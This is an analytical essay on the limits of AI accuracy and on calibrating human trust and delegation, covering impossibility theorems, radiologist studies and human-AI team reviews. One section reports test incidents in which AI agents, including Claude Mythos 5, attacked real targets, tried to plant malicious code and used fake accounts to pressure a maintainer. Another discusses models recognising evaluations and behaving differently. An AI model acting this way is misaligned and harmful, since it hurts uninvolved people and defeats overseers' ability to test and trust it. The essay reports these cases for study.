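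The theorem has little bearing on calibrated prediction in the usual sense. Suppose *A* answers "halts" in 60% of its runs on each of 100 ordinary programs, and 60 of them halt. As forecasts, those 60% rates exactly match the share of programs that halt. But each program either halts or doesn't, so its chance of halting is 0 or 1, and *A* violates Panigrahy and Sharan's condition on all 100. A forecaster could also be completely wrong about one contrived program in a long list with hardly any effect on its calibration.

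### The consistent reasoning paradox

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024), Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues found a related limit in much simpler problems, which a specialised AI can solve without error. A system with *consistent reasoning* that correctly answers one description of a problem also correctly answers every equivalent description. For example, it should give the same answer to "Tell me the time!" and "What is the time?"

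In one example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver *a*₁ and *a*₂ per second, and the problem is to choose how long each should last so that the total time is as short as possible. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, the patient should have only the second treatment, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, any division of the dose between the two minimizes the total time.

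The difficulty arises because the same number can be described in many ways. A description can be a program that calculates the number to any requested precision. One program for 1/2 might produce 0.5000… and another 0.4999…. However many digits the AI calculates, it may be unable to tell whether a rate is exactly 1/2 or slightly different.

A simplified case shows how the paradox arises. Let *a*₂ be 1/2, and let *a*₁ be either 1/2 or very slightly more or less. If each problem has only one permitted wording, a specialised AI can always be right. It memorises the wording of the problem with equal rates, and for any other wording it calculates digits until a difference appears. If it were given another wording of the equal-rates problem, it would calculate forever but never give a wrong answer.

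If the AI must answer every wording, someone with its code can write a question that it gets wrong. They describe *a*₁ by a program that produces 0.5 while simulating the AI's response to this same question. Once the simulated AI has answered, the program changes the later digits. If the AI chose mainly the second treatment, the program makes *a*₁ slightly above 1/2, so the first was better. If the AI chose mainly the first, the program makes *a*₁ slightly below 1/2, so the second was better. Bastounis and colleagues prove that any AI that always answers will fail on infinitely many such descriptions, however much time and memory it has.

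They conclude that an AI that is never wrong must be able to say "I don't know". They prove that such an AI is possible for these problems if it works with a time limit. In the simplified case, it would compare the rates until the limit, answer with a proof if it found a difference, and otherwise give up. With enough time, it would solve every problem that has a single right answer. It would always give up when the rates were equal, even though any division would be right. It needs the time limit because no program can identify in advance all the descriptions on which it should give up.

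In the simplified case, though, the errors hardly matter. In the theorem, an answer's error is its distance from the best pair of durations, not the time the patient loses. If two rates differ only after hundreds of digits, choosing the slower treatment lengthens the session by too little to measure.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no randomised checker can detect the AI's errors with probability above 1/2 on *every* input. The theorem still allows a checker to correctly judge the AI's answers to 99.9% of the questions people actually ask, so they go too far when they infer that a human-level AI can't be "almost sure" that it is right.

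### How often such questions come up

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, used a similar argument to prove that every language model must give false answers in a formal model of the world. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that a system can fail on infinitely many inputs and still have an arbitrarily small probability of failing. For example, suppose half of all questions are one word long, a quarter are two words, an eighth are three, and so on. An AI that gets every question longer than 20 words wrong and the rest right will fail on infinitely many possible questions, but only about once in every million questions asked.

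Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of error arbitrarily small. Their proof uses a program that memorises answers to short questions, and the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the questions. The proof supports their conclusion that when false answers are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not a theorem about all possible inputs. It doesn't show that real models make few errors.

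Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case, and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They reply that Gödel's and Turing's theorems also concerned the worst case, yet still identified the limits of mathematics and computation. They also speculate that programs that query an AI about themselves may become plausible as AI systems become more general.

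In computer security, an attacker with a copy of an AI code scanner could write a program that runs the scanner on its own code and then does the opposite of what the scanner predicted. A low average error rate offers little protection when an attacker chooses which programs get scanned. But if the scanner abstains and the user doesn't run the program, the user loses only a program that nobody needed.

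The questions in the consistent reasoning paradox are harder to ask in practice. Bastounis and colleagues show how to write them using the AI's own code plus at most about 3,300 characters of MATLAB. They say only the code for basic arithmetic is needed, but a large neural network has no obvious separate part for arithmetic, so the question might have to include the whole model. They also argue that a human-level AI can't reject questions for being too long, because a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of any string of zeros ending in 1. But the person can ignore almost all of that string, whereas the AI couldn't ignore most of a question built from its code.

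The theorems are a poor guide to what AI systems get wrong on ordinary programs. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,328 programs from a software-verification competition. GPT-5 scored 0.98 for programs that always stop and 0.97 for those that may run forever, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. It answered "unknown" only 0.5% of the time. But when it correctly said that a program might run forever, it gave a valid proof only 41% of the time.

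GPT-5 is not accurate in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense, because it sometimes answers wrongly when it could have abstained. Abstaining more often can help. The competition score of a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, rose from 225 to 2,895 when the researchers accepted an answer only if ten attempts agreed. The scoring rules heavily penalise wrong answers but not abstentions.

### The same argument applied to people

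A person can be in the same position as *A*. Suppose Maria is asked whether the light on a box will stay off for the next minute. The light comes on if she says "yes" and stays off otherwise. If Maria never says anything false, she can't say "yes". Her friends know this about her, so they can be certain the light will stay off.

Panigrahy and Sharan claim only that, for each accurate and trusted AI, there are problems that people can solve and the AI can't. The theorem doesn't show that people reason better than machines, and they say they never meant it to. They distinguish their result from the arguments of John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who held that Gödel's theorem shows that human mathematical insight is beyond any machine. A standard objection to those arguments is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound.

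That is true, but people have an advantage only because the problem is about the AI system rather than about them. Turing made a similar point in 1950: a person who defeats one machine this way has not defeated all machines at once. A developer could build a new system, *A*′, that gives the right answer for *G*. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that someone can then write a new program about *A*′, which creates the same problem again. No sequence of improvements will therefore produce a system without such gaps, but each gap may have no practical importance.

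### Why AI systems can still prove famous theorems

In 2026, AI systems solved several mathematical problems that had been open for generations. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company fully formalised the solution in Lean. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that the Lean community verified it within a day.

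None of this conflicts with the theorems, which don't imply that an AI must fail on problems people find hard. *G* is easy for everyone except *A* because *G*'s behaviour depends on *A*'s answer, whereas the truth of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't depend on what Claude says about it.

Turing's theorem also rules out only a single method that works for every program, so it can still be possible to settle a particular case. For example, mathematicians can write a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stops only if it finds one. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the hypothesis showed that this program will run forever.

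An AI can far surpass people in mathematics and still lack human-level reasoning as Panigrahy and Sharan define it. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports the mathematician James Maynard's remark that no human yet fully understands the proof. If Claude were accurate and people trusted it, it would still have to abstain on its own version of *G*′.

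Readers can check Claude's proofs with Lean, so Claude can make many false starts as long as only proofs that pass the check count as answers. Claude and Lean together then form a system that abstains when it has no valid proof. For people who assume that Lean never accepts a false proof, Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem applies to this system. The system must leave some questions unanswered, including questions about whether Lean is reliable.

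The Lean community's statement on the Riemann proof, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), partly addresses that worry. Two of the programs that checked the proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. Those guarantees are relative to set theory, so they depend on assumptions the checkers can't justify on their own.

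## Whether people and AI systems meet the assumptions

A reader who checks an AI's proof in Lean doesn't need to know anything about the AI. Most of the other theorems assume more about both the person and the AI. Many assume that people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which gives the way to update probabilities on new evidence, and some also assume that people know how accurate they are. The results on value alignment assume that an AI has stable preferences. Anyone who applies a theorem to a real system usually also assumes that the system will behave in use as it did in tests.

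### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Someone who follows Bayes' rule and has correct beliefs about an AI can't expect to lose by seeing its advice, because they would ignore it whenever it didn't help. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this on 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients and estimated the probability of various conditions. Alongside the X-ray, they saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI, a model from 2019, used only the X-ray. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured errors against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

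The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but didn't significantly reduce their average error. Access to clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced that error by 4%.

The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. AI advice helped when the AI was nearly certain that a condition was absent, and did harm when the AI was unsure. It also helped when the radiologists would have been unsure without it, and did harm when they would have been confident that the condition was absent. With AI advice, 48% of the radiologists improved. Offering some of them money for accuracy made no significant difference.

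To find out why, the researchers looked at the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI, and fitted the equation

$$\log O_{\text{after}} = b\,\log L_{\text{AI}} + d\,\log O_{\text{before}}.$$

*O* is the odds of a condition, the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. *L* is how many times likelier the AI's output would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. Bayes' rule sets both weights, *b* and *d*, to 1 and calculates *L* given what the radiologist has already learned from the X-ray. In the version that fitted best, *b* was 0.26, *d* was 0.88, and *L* was calculated without that information. So the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight and treated it as independent of their own judgment, although both came from the same image.

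Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and that a shadow on an X-ray makes a radiologist 40% confident that a patient has it. The AI's estimate is 30%. Considered alone, 30% is evidence for the condition because it is three times the base rate, so the fitted equation raises the radiologist's estimate to 50%. But the AI's estimate already reflects the shadow, so 30% is probably a reason for the radiologist to go below 40%.

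Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving an AI too little weight can't by itself make its advice harmful if people weigh their own evidence correctly. When people also make other mistakes, correcting only this one could make their judgments worse. If a hospital persuaded this radiologist to give the AI full weight but didn't explain the overlap, the estimate would rise above 70%.

The researchers leave open whether the radiologists broke Bayes' rule or applied it with a mistaken understanding of how the AI works, which training might correct. They find that unless these errors are corrected, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. The errors are a bigger problem for theorems about advice than for theorems about delegation, because a principal who delegates a case doesn't have to combine two opinions.

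### Whether people with AI beat the better of the two

Better-calibrated trust doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to guess from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 cases, workers made a guess and then chose between it and the AI's. Workers who saw the AI's confidence chose its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see it relied on the AI about equally often at every confidence level.

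Showing the AI's confidence therefore improved trust calibration, but it had no significant effect on the accuracy of the final answers. The workers alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. The workers were less accurate than the AI even when it was unsure, so those who rightly doubted it had no better judgment of their own to use instead. The experiment had eight versions with nine people in each, so it could also have been too small to detect a modest gain. Another nine participants saw explanations of the AI's predictions, which improved neither trust calibration nor accuracy.

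Larger reviews reached similar conclusions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. The figures below are differences measured in standard deviations, so if scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 points, 0.53 means 5.3 points.

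| People with AI compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A study that compares people with and without AI will therefore usually make the AI look helpful, even if the AI would have done better alone. In the 2024 review, human-AI combinations did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. We would expect this if people often overrule an AI that is more accurate than they are. A Bayesian with correct beliefs who saw the AI's answer could at least match the AI's performance by always accepting that answer.

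The figure of −0.35 is less certain than +0.53, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to −0.18, and results differed greatly between experiments. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combinations, because whichever party happened to score higher in an experiment counts as the better one. The AI agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

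Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the radiologists' results, since dividing the work leaves less need to merge two opinions about the same thing.

### How people learn about an AI

Even someone who combines opinions perfectly needs to know how good the AI is. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how 240 adults in the United States learned this. Participants worked through ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures, in random order. For each one, they chose whether to answer or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90%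 of the picture questions.

How far a Bayesian should revise an estimate depends on how firmly they held it. The researchers inferred this firmness by asking participants beforehand how they would revise their estimate of the AI's accuracy if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right half the time and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen it get two out of four answers right. One more right answer makes three out of five, so their estimate should rise to 60%. On average, participants revised their estimates in the right direction but only 52% as far as they should have, which in this example would mean rising only to about 55%. Careless answers to the hypothetical questions could explain part of the shortfall, since errors in the benchmark would make participants look less responsive than they were.

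Participants also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Those whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict, because participants were using what looked like the same assistant, and a system that is good at one thing is often good at others. The carry-over was misleading here because accuracy differed so much between tasks. Someone who went from picture questions to grammar would start too optimistic and then learn too slowly.

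Ten questions may not be enough to correct such a mistake. In Demski and Berns's model, the human inductor eventually learns from settled questions how far to trust an AI, but it has unlimited time to do so.

### Knowing one's own accuracy

Whether people delegate also depends on how good they think they are at the task. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, a 10-point rise in someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, while a 10-point rise in their confidence in themselves lowered the odds by about 14%. A person with an accurate view of the AI can therefore still choose the wrong decisions to keep if they misjudge their own ability.

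People misjudge their own accuracy. For example, the most confident judges of AI debates were right less often than they expected. According to Agarwal and colleagues, people with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gain more from AI, while a radiologist's experience and unaided accuracy don't reliably predict the gain. This suggests that choosing the most experienced radiologists to work with an AI might not help, though it doesn't prove that teaching people about their own accuracy would.

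Overconfidence matters more for some theorems than for others. A principal who overestimates their own accuracy will set too high a bar for delegating, but human-alignment depends only on the order of a person's confidence levels. If a loan officer says 90% when the true probability is 75%, and 70% when it is 60%, higher confidence still goes with a higher true probability, so the theorem still applies.

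### A model that called an attack harmful and carried it out

Herrmann and colleagues' theorem compares the principal's preferences with the AI's, so it assumes that the AI has preferences. Events in July 2026 cast doubt on how well anyone can identify those preferences. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks, under conditions that its *Incident Report* (2026) describes as deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges, according to its technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed,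 and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. But when researchers asked the model about such an attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

The model might have stable preferences under which finishing the task outweighs the harm, just as people do things they admit are harmful. A principal could still describe the model with a utility function, but couldn't discover that function by asking the model which acts are harmful. Or the model might give harm a lot of weight in conversation and very little in the middle of a task. It would then have no single set of preferences for a principal to compare with their own, and the principal could learn little about value alignment in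 one setting by measuring it in the other.

The replays can't fully separate preferences from beliefs, because the model may not have accepted that the target was real. An AI that doesn't care about a victim and one that doubts the victim exists may make the same choices. AISI's technical paper does not establish how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports both kinds of fault in a separate set of incidents, in which Anthropic's models entered real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic had described milder forms of this behaviour in earlier system cards, the documents that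 developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Its testing had identified these kinds of problem but not how serious they could become.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A test that finds no misbehaviour can be just as hard to generalise from. Before the July incident, Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four AI models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed sabotage. The July incident involved different models and a different task, so it doesn't contradict this result, but the result would have been a poor reason to expect good behaviour in a cyber test.

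Developers can design new tests after an incident. After one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI tested how often a model with a difficult or impossible task attacked something outside its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time.

That is a large improvement on the test, but the models may have recognized that they were being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, found signs of it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model was set to reason at length. OpenAI acknowledges in the model's system card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests show. The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI's next system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The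 System Card* (November 2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness.

This weakens any upper limit that 124 clean tests put on *m*, the share of cases in which an AI tries to give the wrong answer. If the AI recognises 41% of the tests and behaves well on those regardless of how it would behave in real use, only about 73 tests are informative, and the limit rises from 2.4% to 4%.

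These are worst-case figures, because a model may recognise a test and behave no differently. It may also recognise tests without showing it, in which case 41.1% is too low. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but also remarked more often that they were being tested. Either better values or better detection of tests could explain the lower attack rate.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that considers a test harmless might attack a simulated company that it would leave alone in real life. The incidents Anthropic investigated show the danger of a model mistaking a real company for part of a simulation. Removing every clue that reveals a test would therefore help evaluators, but developers also need models that behave well when they wrongly think nothing is at stake.

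### Predictions and standards

This evidence can refute a prediction that relies on a theorem, but not the theorem itself, which only states what follows from its premises. For example, it would have been wrong to predict that AI advice couldn't harm radiologists because extra information doesn't harm a Bayesian with correct beliefs. The equilibrium of the Confidence Game also poorly predicted when a language model would bluff.

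The same mathematics can also serve as a *standard* for what someone ought to do or how well they could do. Radiologists who depart from Bayes' rule don't refute it, just as people who add up a bill wrongly don't refute arithmetic. Agarwal and colleagues use the mathematics this way when they calculate that the best combination of a radiologist's opinion and the AI's would be more accurate than 86% of radiologists. The gap between that accuracy and what the radiologists achieved measures how much accuracy might improve with better training or a better system.

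Under Herrmann and colleagues' theorem, universal delegation requires close agreement in values. AISI's replays give a principal who cares about strangers good reason to think that Mythos 5 doesn't meet this requirement, but they don't show that universal delegation is possible without it.

Some standards are too demanding to be useful. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, define miscalibrated trust as the reward that a team of people and AI systems loses by not making the best choice every time:

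$$T = \sum_t R_t^{*} - \sum_t r_t.$$

*R*\* is the highest possible reward for decision *t*, and *r* is the reward the team received. If each right decision is worth one point, the principal who followed an 80%-accurate AI in the wrong cases, and so made 40 mistakes, loses 40 points. A principal who always follows the AI loses 20. The measure correctly favours always following the AI, but it counts the remaining 20 errors as miscalibrated trust even if nobody could have predicted them. By this standard, someone who sensibly follows a very good weather forecast is miscalibrated whenever the forecast is wrong.

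Part of the loss seems avoidable. Henrique and Santos trained algorithms on past cases to choose whose opinion to follow. In three existing datasets, following the algorithms' choices would have earned between 10% and 38% more than the original decision-makers did. But the researchers calculated these gains afterwards and didn't test whether people would follow the algorithms' recommendations.

Evidence about people also matters for standards, because getting closer to a standard isn't always better. The radiologist who gives the AI full weight follows Bayes' rule in one more respect than before but makes a worse estimate. If a hospital can't teach its radiologists to allow for overlapping evidence, it may do better to stop showing them the AI's predictions in cases where those predictions do harm.

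### Whether trust is the right thing to calibrate

Michaela Benk and Kacper Sokol think that researchers have put too much emphasis on trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, published in October 2026, describes a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes the path, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the AI's claim, but the decision may still have been a poor one, because waiting for the fog to clear, turning back or asking a more experienced hiker might have been better.

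Relying on an AI is only one way to manage uncertainty. People can also follow a rule fixed in advance or proceed in small steps. Research on trust calibration usually covers what happens after someone has chosen to consult an AI, so it can leave out the more important choice of which strategy to use.

Benk and Sokol also distinguish small worlds from large ones. In a *small world*, people know all the options, possible states of the world and consequences, though they may not know the probabilities. In a *large world*, some of these are unknown and may be unknowable. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected utility theory, thought it ridiculous to apply the theory to large worlds. Benk and Sokol accept that trust calibration is useful in small worlds, where there is a fact about whether the AI was right. They object that researchers have extended it to medicine, law enforcement and finance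 without checking that its assumptions still hold.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also supports the claim that trust is only part of the decision. It argues that delegation should depend as well on how easily someone can check and undo the result. Asking an AI to draft an email requires less trust than letting it delete a database. People also care about an AI's purpose, not only its performance. Everett and colleagues note that people strongly distrust autonomous weapons, largely on moral grounds, even though such weapons could be more efficient than soldiers.

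Defenders of the formal work can reply that a decision problem may include waiting and turning back as options and a head injury as a consequence, and that moral objections can lower an outcome's utility. The hiker's mistake was to treat a fact about distance as if it settled a question about safety. Local trust already allows for that distinction, because someone can trust an expert about the length of a path but not about the risk of injury.

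They can also argue that vagueness makes experiments hard to interpret. Hullman and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that many experiments on AI advice never fully specify the decision that participants face. Without known payoffs and probabilities, researchers have little basis for saying that someone relied on an AI too much. Benk and Sokol answer that insisting on such details excludes the situations that matter most. They make the same complaint about *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, which they think works only when the decision problem is already specified.

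Their objection is strongest against theorems that say when relying on an AI is safe. Total trust covers every decision problem that can be built from a given list of possible worlds, but no others. If the list leaves out wet ground and missing trees, the guarantee doesn't cover them. The objection is much weaker against negative results. Calibrated confidence can mislead even a loan officer who knows every option and payoff, so calibration isn't sufficient in general, and adding unknown dangers won't change that.

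Benk and Sokol's point that an AI may change what people want is harder to answer. Suppose someone asks an AI whether to leave a well-paid job, comes to care less about money during the conversation, and follows the AI's advice to leave. That decision was a mistake by their old preferences but a good one by their new preferences. The theorems on delegation use a single set of payoffs for the principal and include no rule for choosing between the old and new payoffs when the AI has helped to change them.
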